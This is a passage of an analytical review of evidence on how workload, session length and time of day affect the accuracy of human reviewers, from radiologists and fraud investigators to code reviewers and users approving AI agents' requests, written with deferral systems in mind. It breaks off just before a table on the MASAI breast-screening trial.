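Hospital software records who read each scan and when, so researchers can look for falling accuracy across millions of ordinary decisions. Unlike most laboratory volunteers, radiologists work whole shifts and know that a missed tumour has consequences. But busy shifts, late hours and difficult patients often coincide, which makes their effects hard to separate. The best evidence comes from English breast screening, where researchers randomised the order in which people read mammograms.

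### A randomised trial of reading order

In England two readers examine every woman's mammograms, and both normally work through a batch in the same order. If readers become less vigilant as a batch goes on, both will be least vigilant for the same women. In *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016) tested a simple remedy, which was to have one reader go through the batch in reverse order.

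Just before a reader opened a batch, software picked one of four arrangements at random. In the intervention group, one reader went forwards and the other backwards. In the control group, both went forwards or both went backwards, so a reader could not tell from her own order which group the batch was in. The trial ran for a year at 46 screening centres and covered 1,194,147 women in 37,688 batches, with a median of 35 women each.

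Screening found cancer in 0.88 percent of women when the readers read in opposite orders and in 0.87 percent when they read in the same order. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.02 to 0.04 percentage points. Recalls and disagreements between readers barely differed either.

Using three years of records from eight centres, the researchers had predicted a larger benefit of one extra cancer detected per 2,000 women, or 0.05 percentage points, which lies outside that interval. Routine records had pointed to a benefit that did not appear in a randomised trial, and most of the other evidence on radiologists at work also comes from routine records.

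The trial has several limitations. About 13 percent of women in the intervention group did not have their mammograms read in the planned order. At most centres the second reader could look up the first reader's decision, though the result was the same at the 16 centres that hid it. A batch of 40 takes only 20 to 30 minutes to read, about as long as the vigilance decrement takes to develop fully in the laboratory. Both groups had the same number of cases, so the trial could not show whether readers would do better with fewer.

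In the trial, screening found cancer in 0.85 percent of women whose batch was the first of the day for both readers, and in the same percentage of those whose batch came later in the day for both. This weakly suggests that there was no large loss of detection over the day, although nobody randomised which batches came first.

### Sessions of up to 200 readings

Readers often go straight from one batch to the next. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, used the trial's timestamps to reconstruct these longer sessions, treating any gap of 20 minutes or more as a break. They analysed data from 360 readers and 1,069,566 women. They also knew which women had developed symptoms and been diagnosed with cancer within three years of screening. They could therefore count cancers that both readers had missed, which was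 not possible in the Norwegian study of batches.

| Women read since the last break | Share the reader would recall | Average time per woman |
|---|---|---|
| Start of session | 4.66% | 73.7 seconds |
| 100 | 3.69% | 60.6 seconds |
| 200 | 3.24% | 55.1 seconds |

Specificity rose as recalls fell, and sensitivity did not change significantly. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues conclude that these readers had no vigilance decrement and that their accuracy improved over the session. At the median pace of 36 seconds per woman, 200 readings take two hours.

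In the trial, one reader's early cases were the other's late ones, and recalls fell and reading sped up over the session in both orders. This makes it less likely that the pattern arose because the women at the start of a session had more suspicious mammograms. The pattern also held among sessions of the same length, so it doesn't come from quick readers with low recall rates choosing to work longer.

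Almost half of the fall in recalls came in the first 40 readings, which looks more like readers settling in than tiring. Readers recalled the most women at the start of the working day, and after a short break their recall rate rose only part of the way back to that level. Craig Abbey and colleagues saw an even faster change in more than 120,000 three-dimensional mammograms (EMJ's *Batch Reading in Breast Cancer Screening Cuts False Positives and Speeds Diagnosis*). False positives fell from 15.5 percent on the first case of a batch to 10.5 percent by the third, and reading time fell from 3.2 to 2.7 minutes, while sensitivity remained stable. Abbey's team thinks readers' perception adapts to the images they have just seen (AuntMinnie's *Batch reading of DBT exams leads to reader performance boost*).

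### How far sensitivity may have fallen

The result on missed cancers is less reassuring than "no significant change" sounds. In the 2024 analysis, every five further readings multiplied the odds of detecting a cancer by 0.998, with a confidence interval from 0.994 to 1.0008. Two hundred readings contain 40 such steps:

$$0.998^{40} \approx 0.92, \qquad 0.994^{40} \approx 0.79, \qquad 1.0008^{40} \approx 1.03.$$

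By the end of a long session, a reader may have found about 8 percent fewer cancers, though the data are compatible with anything from 21 percent fewer to 3 percent more.

In Norway, Backmann and colleagues estimated that sensitivity fell to 84.8 percent by the 200th reading in a batch, a relative fall of about 4 percent since the tenth reading and well inside the English range. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that recall thresholds explain why only the Norwegian fall was significant. English readers may recall women on such slight signs that they would miss few cancers if their threshold rose somewhat, while Norwegian readers start from a threshold where the same rise would make them miss more. That may be right, but the two results are close enough that there may be no real difference to explain.

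By the central estimate for England, a reader near her 200th woman recalls 14 fewer women and finds about 0.6 fewer cancers per 1,000 women than she did at the start. Roughly 22 women avoid a recall for each additional cancer she misses. The second reader may still catch that cancer, but a deferral system with one reviewer per case has no second reader.

### Why the English readers held up

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues propose that during a long session, readers come to need stronger evidence before they report a finding and stop searching sooner, but can still tell abnormal cases from normal ones as well as before. Rare targets had the same effects on Wolfe and Van Wert's volunteers. Stopping sooner need not make an expert much less accurate, because her first glance at a mammogram already directs her to the parts that matter.

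Working conditions in the study were also favorable. All the readers were qualified specialists who had to read at least 5,000 women's mammograms a year, and they set their own pace and chose when to take breaks. This freedom protects patients but complicates the result. A reader who feels her attention slipping can stop after 120 women, so the 200th reading happens only in sessions where she felt able to go on. Comparing sessions of equal length doesn't remove this selection. The study therefore supports letting radiologists read for as long as they choose, as Taylor-Phillips and colleagues recommend. It gives much less support to a deferral policy that keeps filling a reviewer's queue until the end of the working day.

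### Busy shifts have more chances for error

Other researchers have looked at whole shifts and found that major errors tended to occur on busier ones. Hanna, Lamoureux and colleagues (2018), in *Effect of shift schedule and volume on interpretive accuracy*, studied a company whose radiologists read scans remotely for hospitals. Reviewers found 4,294 major errors in 2,922,377 examinations, or about 1.5 per 1,000. Shifts with a major error averaged 119 examinations, compared with 68 for all shifts.

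That looks like strong evidence that volume causes errors. But a busy shift has more chances for an error even if every examination carries the same risk. Suppose the risk is a small constant $\varepsilon$. A shift with $V$ examinations then contains an error with probability of about $\varepsilon V$, so a shift with twice the volume is twice as likely to be among the shifts with errors. If $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of volume over all shifts, the average volume of shifts with errors is

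$$\frac{E[V \cdot \varepsilon V]}{E[\varepsilon V]} = \mu + \frac{\sigma^2}{\mu} = 67.6 + \frac{60.24^2}{67.6} \approx 121.$$

Radiologists whose accuracy never changed would therefore have produced about the same gap that Hanna and colleagues observed. The comparison of averages is no evidence that volume does harm, though this doesn't prove that volume is harmless.

The comparison of shift lengths has the same problem. Health Imaging's *Long hours, high volumes escalate likelihood of radiologist error* reports that shifts without major errors averaged 7.98 hours and shifts with them averaged 8.97. If radiologists read at a steady rate and with constant accuracy, the same formula gives an average of about 8.9 hours for shifts with errors.

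Hanna and colleagues also report that errors peaked between the tenth and twelfth hours. This would be better evidence of tiredness, because fewer radiologists are still working by then. But their abstract compares the number of errors in each hour, not the number per examination. It also gives 8.97 hours as the average time into the shift at which errors occurred, which is hard to reconcile with shifts that mostly lasted about eight hours.

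### Error rates by volume in neuroradiology

Dividing errors by examinations accounts for the extra chances to make an error when radiologists read more examinations. In *Shift Volume Directly Impacts Neuroradiology Error Rate*, Ivanovic, Broadhead and colleagues (2024) used 643 errors by specialists in brain and spine imaging at a US academic hospital between 2014 and 2020 to calculate an overall rate of 2.36 errors per 1,000 CT and MRI examinations.

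| Examinations in the shift | Errors found per 1,000 examinations |
|---|---|
| 11 to 24 | 1.59 |
| 25 to 66 | 2.44 |
| 67 to 90 | 3.03 |
| 91 or more | 2.07 |

Few shifts were in the last group, so its lower rate may be chance. With a different grouping, shifts of 19 or fewer examinations had the lowest rate, 1.34 per 1,000. (Ivanovic and colleagues describe the rate for 67 to 90 examinations as "226% higher" than this. It is 2.26 times as high, or 126 percent higher.)

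Between the first and third rows of the table, accuracy falls by 0.14 percentage points. Using the midpoint of each range, the busier shifts have about 60 more examinations, so each extra examination is associated with a drop of 0.0024 percentage points. This drop is small, but it applies to every examination in the shift. If volume caused the errors, giving one more examination to a radiologist who reads 50 would add about 0.0012 errors across those 50, compared with about 0.0024 on the added examination itself. This loss on the other cases, the marginal load cost, would raise the expected errors from the added case by half.

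Haste is a plausible cause of the higher error rate. In a nine-hour shift, a radiologist has 30 minutes per examination when reading 18, 12 minutes when reading 45 and about 7 minutes when reading 78. The time per examination falls most between light and medium shifts, which is also where the error rate rises fastest per added examination.

However, shifts lasted between 6 and 12 hours and the analysis did not adjust for shift length, so some of the high-volume shifts may simply have been long ones. Ivanovic and colleagues also chose the cutoffs that separated the groups most significantly, which tends to exaggerate differences. They recommend a limit of 19 to 26 examinations a shift, but the data are too weak to support such a precise figure, especially as someone else would have to read the remaining scans.

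Diagnostic Imaging's *Study Assesses Contributing Factors to Diagnostic Errors in Neuroradiology* describes a related study in which the same group compared examinations with errors to 1,019 without. Those with errors came from shifts averaging 50 examinations, and the others from shifts averaging 45.4. This gap is far smaller than the one between Hanna's shifts, as one would expect when researchers compare individual examinations. Radiologists also spent longer on the examinations they got wrong, 16.3 minutes against 14.8. Those cases were probably harder, which can both slow the reading and lead to a mistake.

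### Nights, late hours and Fridays

Trainees working overnight show the clearest rise in errors at the end of a shift. Ruutiainen and colleagues (2013), in *Increased error rates in preliminary reports issued by radiology residents*, compared 8,062 preliminary reports with the final versions by senior staff and found 79 major discrepancies, about 1 percent. In the last two hours of a 12-hour night shift, the odds of a major discrepancy were 1.94 times as high as earlier in the shift (confidence interval 1.18 to 3.21). If those two hours produced a sixth of the reports, the rate rose from about 0.85 to 1.6 percent, or nearly eight more major errors per 1,000 reports. The end of a night shift also falls in the early morning, and Ruutiainen and colleagues name both fatigue and a disrupted body clock as possible causes.

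Comparisons between day and night generally show smaller differences. *Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging* (2025), a review, cites major discrepancy rates of 0.13 percent by day and 0.14 percent overnight for X-rays, ultrasound and CT. For MRI and CT scans of blood vessels, the rates were 0.15 percent by day, 0.20 percent in the evening and 0.23 percent overnight. Per 10,000 examinations, there was one more major discrepancy overnight than by day in the first group and eight more in the second. In *Discrepancies between Radiology Specialists and Residents in Fracture Detection from Musculoskeletal Radiographs*, errors on 1,006 bone X-rays did not differ significantly between morning, evening and night. With only about 100 errors, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate difference.

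A lighter workload may offset the effects of working at night. At the Shanghai hospital that Wu and colleagues studied, senior radiologists corrected a slightly smaller share of reports from night shifts than from day shifts, though the difference was not significant. Staff wrote about 20 reports an hour at night and about 26 during the day. The hospital also gives its radiologists 24 hours of rest before a night shift, and this may explain the result instead.

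To look for signs of fatigue, Jan Vosshenrich and colleagues (2021) measured how much senior radiologists in Basel changed the wording of 117,402 reports by trainees (RSNA, *Study Shows Fatigue Affects Quality of Radiology Resident Reporting*). They used the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of words that two texts share divided by the number of words that appear in either. It equals 1 if the senior changes nothing. On Fridays the average fell from 0.85 at 8 a.m. to 0.69 at 5 p.m., and Friday reports needed more editing than those from any other day.

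The similarity between trainees' reports and the versions edited by seniors recovered for a while after lunch, which is consistent with fatigue. It also rose when a rested trainee joined an on-call shift, but the newcomer's own reports could have raised the average without anyone else improving. Correcting a missed tumour and rewording a clumsy sentence both lower similarity, so these figures can't be converted into accuracy lost per case. Similarity also depends on the seniors, who may edit differently on a Friday afternoon.

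### Errors that nobody finds

Workplace records contain only the errors that someone noticed. Ivanovic and colleagues found errors by reviewing corrected reports and by giving each radiologist on duty three randomly chosen examinations to check. They cite earlier estimates that radiologists make major errors in 2 to 6 percent of readings, or 20 to 60 per 1,000. If those estimates apply to their study, the 2.36 per 1,000 they found would be between one in 25 and one in eight of the errors that occurred.

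Undiscovered errors do little harm to the comparison if they make up the same fraction of errors on every shift. Suppose instead that radiologists always make 20 errors per 1,000 examinations, and that colleagues discover 8 percent of them after quiet shifts and 15 percent after busy ones. The recorded rates would be 1.6 and 3.0 errors per 1,000, almost exactly the rise that Ivanovic and colleagues report, even though accuracy never changed. This could happen if busy shifts bring sicker patients, who have more follow-up scans and so more chances for an old mistake to be discovered. Nobody has shown that it happened in this hospital. In the related comparison, emergency and inpatient scans made up 63.7 percent of the examinations with errors and 59.9 percent of those without, so the two groups of patients differed little in that respect.

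Bias can also make heavy workloads look safer than they are, if the people who check reports are rushed on busy days and overlook more errors. Ivanovic and colleagues suspect another bias in this direction, because busy shifts may include more simple scans. English screening is less exposed to these problems because a second person reads every woman's mammograms and the cancer registry records later diagnoses, whatever the hour or the length of the queue.

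### Radiologists who choose their next case

Researchers who compare early and late cases need them to be alike, but radiologists often choose the order in which they read cases. Ibanez, Clark and colleagues (2018), in *Discretionary Task Ordering*, studied 2.4 million cases at a service that assigned each case to a doctor's queue at random. The doctors tended to depart from the queue order by picking cases they expected to finish quickly and by grouping similar cases, and they did so more as they gained experience.

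If doctors take the quick cases first, the slow ones are left for the end of the shift. Errors will then rise with the hour even if nobody gets tired. Ibanez and colleagues report in their online appendix that doctors departed from the given order more often when the queue was longer or more varied. The doctors also read faster when the queue was longer and, to a small extent, later in the shift.

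The random assignment let Ibanez and colleagues estimate how reordering affects speed. Reordering slowed doctors down, especially when they picked the shortest cases, presumably because looking through a list and choosing takes time. Grouping similar cases saved time when the queue happened to put them together, but not when doctors grouped them themselves. A deferral system could therefore group similar cases for its reviewers, but Ibanez and colleagues measured reading time, so their results don't show whether grouping would change accuracy.

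Pay can also influence reading order. Bernardo Quiroga and colleagues studied a platform on which radiologists working from home pick scans from a shared pool (Imaging Technology News, 2023). Radiologists picked up low-priority scans sooner when those scans paid well for the work involved, according to Radiology Business' *Remote radiologists prioritize financial gain when choosing reads*. On such a platform, the mix of cases a radiologist reads at a given hour partly reflects her preferences.

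In the Norwegian screening data, radiologists correctly flagged cancer in 48 per 1,000 mammograms read singly, with no others within 15 minutes, but in only 3.6 per 1,000 read in batches of more than 120. Backmann and colleagues think that staff sometimes told readers about suspicious mammograms, and that readers then looked at these first. The researchers therefore left the first three positions of each batch out of their model. Even with those positions excluded, cancers would be rarer in the rest of the batch, and rarity by itself can make readers miss more of them.

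### Separating load, time on task and the hour

The English and Norwegian studies of batches examine the effect of time on task. In both, false alarms fall as reading goes on, but the results do not rule out a modest loss of sensitivity over 200 readings. Comparisons of day and night shifts examine the effect of the time of day, although staffing and patients also change at night. Ruutiainen's results for the last two hours of a shift and Vosshenrich's for Friday afternoons combine both effects. Evidence that more cases make each decision worse comes mainly from Ivanovic and colleagues, whose study is much weaker than the ones on batches.

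The difference between laboratory and field results has several likely causes. A mammogram stays in view until the reader has decided, unlike the double steps of Mackworth's clock. Radiologists also choose their breaks and care about the outcome. Starting thresholds differ too, because laboratory volunteers raise few false alarms even at the start, while English screening readers begin a session by recalling far more women than have cancer. So if these readers become more reluctant to recall women, they mostly avoid false alarms.

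The harm from long sessions may depend on pace. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe a study of 22 baggage screeners at an international airport, who controlled the timing themselves. Their detection of simulated threats declined little over time when bags came at a low or medium rate, but it did decline when the rate was high. If radiologists react the same way, the reassuring results from breast screening would not apply to a department where a deferral policy sends cases faster than people can comfortably read them.

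To measure the effect of load directly, researchers would have to vary the number of cases at random and then check a fixed share of the decisions. The service that Ibanez and colleagues studied already met the first condition, because its software assigned cases at random and some doctors got longer queues than others by chance. Researchers could compare the error rates of doctors with longer and shorter queues without worrying that busy days bring sicker patients.

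## Alert queues in banks, clinics and software teams

When machine-generated flags fill a queue in a bank, clinic or software team, staff can leave some cases unreviewed or look at them less closely, whereas a radiology department has to report every scan eventually. Their records usually show whether a reviewer accepted or dismissed a flag, but seldom whether that decision was correct.

### The alerts that U.S. Bank left unreviewed

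U.S. Bank, then the fifth largest bank in the United States, limited its money-laundering alerts to the number its staff could handle. Its software checked transactions against 22 rules, and the bank capped the alerts from the six rules that raised the most. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime agency, describes these caps in its *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018). In 2012 the bank had more than $340 billion in assets and only 30 investigators.

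The bank had investigators review samples of alerts from just below the cutoff to find out what it was missing because of the caps. In the year to November 2011, an average of half the sampled transactions led to a suspicious activity report, which US banks file with the authorities. The share was regularly above 25 percent and reached 80 percent, according to *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, 2018). Employees asked for more staff and lower thresholds, but the bank stopped the tests in April 2012 and kept the caps until 2014.

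The bank later reviewed six months of transactions, which produced 24,179 more alerts and 2,121 more reports. That is about one report for every 11 alerts, compared with one for every two in the earlier samples. The sampled alerts were probably the most suspicious of those the bank had dropped, because they were closest to the cutoff. But the later review also covered other gaps in the bank's monitoring, so the two rates are not strictly comparable. A report also records only a suspicion, which may be wrong.

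In February 2018 the bank's owner, U.S. Bancorp, agreed to pay $528 million to settle criminal charges, including $75 million for a banking regulator. FinCEN set its own penalty at $185 million. Of that, $70 million went to the Treasury, and payments to other agencies counted toward the rest. The law firm Paul, Weiss, in *U.S. Bancorp Enters into Deferred Prosecution Agreement and Related Resolutions* (2018), put the total across four agencies at $613 million. The penalties also covered other failings, such as the bank's delay in reporting a customer who ran an illegal lending business.

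The caps did harm because nobody looked at the suppressed alerts. The bank may also have had a separate problem, with tired investigators closing alerts they should have reported. In 2009 its anti-money-laundering officer warned that staff were "stretched dangerously thin" and projected a 47 percent rise in alerts. But FinCEN's count of missed reports doesn't measure how well investigators judged the alerts they did review.

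Reviewing the extra alerts would have taken about nine more people, each handling 20 a day as in the Rwandan mobile-money scenario. Without new staff, each of the 30 investigators would have had about six more alerts a day. Suppose an investigator already reviews 20 alerts a day, ten of which deserve a report, and she finds nine of those ten. Six more alerts from just below the cutoff would include about three that deserve a report. She would find more in total unless the share she caught fell from 90 percent to below 69 percent. If the six deserved reports only at the average rate in the later review, a fall to 85 percent would cancel the gain.

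A cap on alerts can make sense if extra load makes investigators less accurate, but the loss of accuracy would have had to be very large to justify U.S. Bank's decision to drop the alerts just below its cutoff. Sampling those alerts was a good way to find this out, and any deferral system can do the same by sending reviewers a random sample of the cases that the AI would otherwise decide alone.

### Missing measurements for fraud analysts

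No public study appears to have measured how the accuracy of fraud or money-laundering analysts changes with their workload. The analysts in *PixSim* are simulated, and so are those in FiFAR, a public dataset for testing deferral methods on fraud alerts. Banks keep most real data on backlogs and time per alert private.

Accuracy is hard to measure in money-laundering work because a bank may never learn that it cleared a criminal's transaction. It is easier to measure in card fraud work, since customers dispute payments they did not make. A bank could compare the share of payments cleared during busy and quiet shifts that customers later dispute, provided it assigned alerts to analysts at random.

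### Reminders in primary care

Clinics have better records of how people respond to alerts. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, studied 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at health centres in and around New York. Over three and a half years, software showed them almost 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations and cancer screening.

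Ancker and colleagues compared two explanations of "alert fatigue". Clinicians might have too much information to sort through, especially if much of it is useless, or they might get used to a particular alert and stop noticing it. The table shows the share of reminders that clinicians accepted.

| Measure | Clinicians above the median | Clinicians below the median |
|---|---|---|
| Patient visits per year | 21.8% | 20.6% |
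| Reminders per visit | 15.8% | 26.7% |
| Share of reminders repeated for the same patient that year | 17.0% | 25.4% |

Clinicians with more visits accepted reminders at about the same rate as the others, while those who got more reminders per visit, or a larger share of repeats, accepted them at a lower rate. In a model that adjusted for several of these factors together, the acceptance rate was 30 percent lower for each additional reminder per visit and 10 percent lower for each rise of five percentage points in the share of repeats. Clinicians showed little sign of tuning out new reminders over time. Acceptance peaked early and then declined for only one of six new reminders. That one was for flu vaccination, which many patients get elsewhere as the season goes on.

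If the 30 percent figure were causal, adding reminders could be self-defeating. A clinician who gets four reminders per visit instead of three would accept each with 0.7 times the probability, so the total number she accepts would change by a factor of

$$\frac{4 \times 0.7}{3} \approx 0.93.$$

The fourth reminder would cost more acceptances among the first three than it added. This is an extreme example of a marginal load cost.

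But dismissing reminders may lead to more of them, rather than the other way around. A clinician who dismisses a reminder about an overdue vaccination may see it again at the next visit, whereas one who accepts it may not. Clinicians who dismiss many reminders would then get more reminders per visit and more repeats, even if neither the number nor the repetition affected their decisions.

The study's measure of workload, visits per year, is also weak because it doesn't capture how rushed a clinician is. A part-time doctor with ten minutes per patient can have fewer visits than a full-time colleague with twenty. Ancker and colleagues had no data on time pressure, so their result doesn't rule out an effect of workload per hour.

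Acceptance rates don't measure accuracy either, because many dismissals are correct. Clinicians in the same study accepted less than 1 percent of drug-safety alerts, which may reflect the quality of the alerts more than the clinicians' judgment. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital where the share of alerts that pharmacists overrode fell from 93 to 86 percent after staff removed irrelevant alerts. Removing the worst alerts could have lowered the rate without changing how pharmacists treated the rest.

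Other hospital research suggests that the quality of alerts matters. The review *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* found mainly negative effects in 30 of 48 studies of alerts from wearable monitors, and linked these effects to false alarms and alarms that called for no action. In interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, staff complained of alerts that interrupted them at the wrong moment or were irrelevant to their role. A deferral policy might therefore protect reviewers' attention more by removing useless and repeated cases than by removing the same number at random.

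### Nurses near the end of a shift

Decision fatigue is the idea that making many decisions wears people out, so they fall back on easy or cautious choices. Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) tested this idea using 231,076 calls to a Swedish medical advice line in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*. For most calls, one of 174 nurses rated how urgently the caller needed to see someone, from 0 (wait) to 4 (immediately).

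The shift schedule created something close to an experiment, because on weekday afternoons nurses near the end of a morning shift and nurses who had just arrived took calls from the same line in a practically random order. The first group had worked an average of 6.5 hours and taken almost 26 calls, and the second had worked 0.6 hours and taken about four. Andersson and colleagues registered their analysis before they had access to the data. They predicted that tired nurses would give higher ratings to be safe, and would more often choose the rating they usually gave for that type of complaint.

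Both effects were too small to matter much. Nurses on the morning shift gave ratings 0.07 points higher on average, with a 95 percent interval from about zero to 0.15. Their odds of choosing their usual rating were 7 percent higher, but the interval included no difference. Calls just before and just after a break also differed slightly, but in the opposite direction from the prediction.

Andersson and colleagues report that the data favour no effect over the predicted effects by more than 22 to 1 in every test. These odds are high partly because their model, set before they saw the data, allowed for effects of ten points or more on a scale with a range of four. Compared with effects that large, a small real effect looks much like no effect. The intervals are a better guide, and they still rule out a shift in average urgency of more than about 0.15 points.

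Nurses gave the highest rating to 14.8 percent of calls at around eight in the morning and 21.1 percent at around midnight. But people who call at midnight are probably sicker than those who call at eight, and other clinics are closed. A simpler analysis that ignored these differences would have seemed to confirm decision fatigue. Many earlier studies of decision fatigue relied on comparisons like this.

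The Swedish study did not measure whether the ratings were right. A tired nurse who rates some callers too high and others too low could leave the average unchanged. The two groups also took calls from the same line at the same time, so the comparison tests the effect of work already done, not of a faster pace. Still, the study suggests that seven hours of demanding calls need not make people noticeably more cautious or more reliant on habit.

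### The parole hearings

The best-known evidence for decision fatigue comes from Israeli parole boards. Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011), in *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions*, found that judges granted about 65 percent of requests at the start of a session and almost none at the end. After a food break, the rate returned to about 65 percent.

If tiredness caused this drop, its effect was very large. Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, converts the drop to about two standard deviations, while a replication of mental depletion experiments in 23 laboratories found an effect of 0.04 standard deviations.

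Weinshall-Margel and Shapard offered another explanation. They interviewed people involved in the hearings and learned that prisoners without a lawyer, who are less likely to get parole, usually came last. Danziger and colleagues replied that the downward trend remained after they adjusted for legal representation.

Glöckner's own explanation is about time. Favourable rulings took 7.4 minutes on average and unfavourable ones 5.2, so a judge who avoids starting a long case just before lunch will tend to leave favourable cases for the next session. In his simulation, where 36 percent of cases deserve a favourable ruling, only 12 percent of those cases fit into the last five minutes, compared with 46 percent of the others. Among the cases that fit, only about 13 percent would be favourable:

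$$\frac{0.36 \times 0.12}{0.36 \times 0.12 + 0.64 \times 0.46} \approx 0.13.$$

A judge who never tires would therefore produce a steep decline. Similarly, if fraud analysts avoid opening complicated alerts just before a break, the last alerts of each session will be mostly quick and harmless, and the analysts will seem to become more lenient.

In *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025), two of whom worked on the 2011 study, found a similar but weaker pattern in new data from the same setting. They tested several of Glöckner's predictions and concluded that time management was not the main cause. They estimated that each additional percentage point in the chance of parole lowered the chance of a return to prison by 0.6 percentage points. If the order of cases is close to random, judges late in a session were refusing people they should have released.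 But if prisoners with worse prospects come last, they would get parole less often and return to prison more often, whatever the judges' state of mind. Meier and colleagues found no such imbalance in the characteristics they could observe.

Chatziathanasiou, in *Beware the Lure of Narratives*, objects to legal writers using this doubtful finding to argue for AI in the courts. The finding is also too doubtful to use as a basis for limiting how many cases a reviewer should get.

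### Code review after output doubled

Software companies keep unusually detailed records of review. A developer who wants to change a program submits a pull request, which a colleague usually reviews before the change goes in. In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double the number of completed pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

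Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The total number of pull requests roughly tripled, while the number of people who reviewed them grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines.

| Share of pull requests with | Before the increase | After the increase |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
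| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

With twice as many pull requests per reviewer, these shares mean that each reviewer commented on about as many as before (2.07 × 21/39 ≈ 1.1 times) and approved twice as many without comment. He and colleagues also found that the median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout. It looks as if reviewers had a fairly fixed amount of careful attention, and the additional work got quick approvals or no human review.

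A good change may need no comment, so an approval without one isn't necessarily careless. But pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written drew about 9 percent more human comments than others by the same developer in the same month, after adjusting for size. So it is unlikely that reviewers had less to say simply because AI had made the code easier to approve.

Careful reviews also took longer. Before the increase, one in ten pull requests with a commented review took more than about 63 hours from first edit to completion. That 63-hour threshold rose to a peak of about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. The company's overall delays shortened again mainly because fewer pull requests went through this kind of review.

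Despite all this, the share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly. The company could take this as a sign that review still worked, but reverts are a poor measure of review. A faulty change leads to a revert only if reviewers miss the fault, someone later notices it, and the team decides to undo the change. Roughly,

$$\text{revert rate} = d\,(1 - s)\,r,$$

where $d$ is the share of submitted changes that are faulty, $s$ is the share of those that review stops, and $r$ is the share of the remaining faulty changes that someone later reverts.

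Suppose 10 percent of changes are faulty, review stops half of them, and the team later reverts 40 percent of the faulty changes that get through. The revert rate is then 2 percent of all changes. If review instead stops only a fifth of faulty changes, the faulty changes that get through make up 8 percent of all changes. The revert rate will still be 2 percent if the team reverts only a quarter of those. This could happen if fewer people know the code well enough to notice faults, or if AI makes it easier to repair a change than to undo it.

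In He and colleagues' model, bug fixes per developer grew faster than pull requests overall, by 2.6 times against 1.8 times. The researchers could not tell whether the fixes were for old faults or new ones. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues conclude only that there was no sudden drop in quality.

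Automated review may also have caught faults that hurried people missed, so the company's code could have stayed just as good while human review got worse. To find out, experienced engineers would have to re-examine a random sample of approved changes without knowing who had approved them.

Review did not decline everywhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80 percent of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI, the same share as in early 2024. The review rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the analysis weighted by contributor, so it may come from a few very active people whose work gets little review. Among contributors the paper classes as "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50 percent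 before AI coding agents were in use to below 30 percent.

### Approval requests from AI agents

An AI agent working on someone's computer may ask permission before it takes certain steps. Each request defers a small decision to a reviewer, who is often the person who wants the task finished. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that people who face many such requests develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention to what they approve. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues also expect that systems of many agents can overload human oversight, in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), a report for the Australian government.

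These are predictions, based largely on users' own accounts and research on other kinds of automation. Neither work is an experiment on how people's accuracy changes with the number of requests. The closest measurements come from code review, where people approved far more AI-written work without comment as the volume grew. But code reviewers check a colleague's finished work, while approval requests interrupt a task whose later steps the user can't yet see.

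Mitchell and colleagues also warn that people who hand most of a task to an AI get less practice at it, and may become worse at judging the few decisions that still reach them. If this is right, deferring fewer cases could raise a reviewer's accuracy this week but lower it over the next year. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that companies rotate reviewers, train them to recognise fatigue and make sure they keep using their skills.

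A high approval rate would not by itself prove that users have stopped paying attention. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, ten of which would cause harm. A careful user who refuses nine of those ten, along with five harmless requests, approves 98.6 percent. A user who approves everything without reading it has a rate only 1.4 percentage points higher, but lets through ten harmful actions instead of one. Researchers would need to know which requests were harmful and test whether people refuse fewer of them as the total number of requests grows. The tests would also have to keep harmful requests as rare as they are in practice, because rarity by itself makes people more likely to miss them.

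## Screening programmes in which software sets the human workload

In breast and cervical screening, software already changes how many cases people read and which ones. Breast screening provides the best evidence on results, including a large randomised trial in Sweden. Cervical screening is unusual in having a legal limit on daily workload and an official rule for how much each machine-assisted case counts towards it.

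### The MASAI trial

In the MASAI trial, researchers in southwest Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or AI-supported screening between April 2021 and December 2022. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) describe the procedure in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*.

In the AI-supported group, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations expected at each score. One radiologist read each examination that scored 1 to 9, and two read each that scored 10. The radiologists saw the score in the worklist and next to the images. For scores of 8 and above, the software could also mark suspicious areas, but radiologists had instructions to turn the marks on only after reading the examination. The software also flagged the riskiest 1 percent of examinations.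 Radiologists were supposed to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, and they recalled 39 percent of them.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The table combines these results with the earlier figures from Hernström and colleagues.

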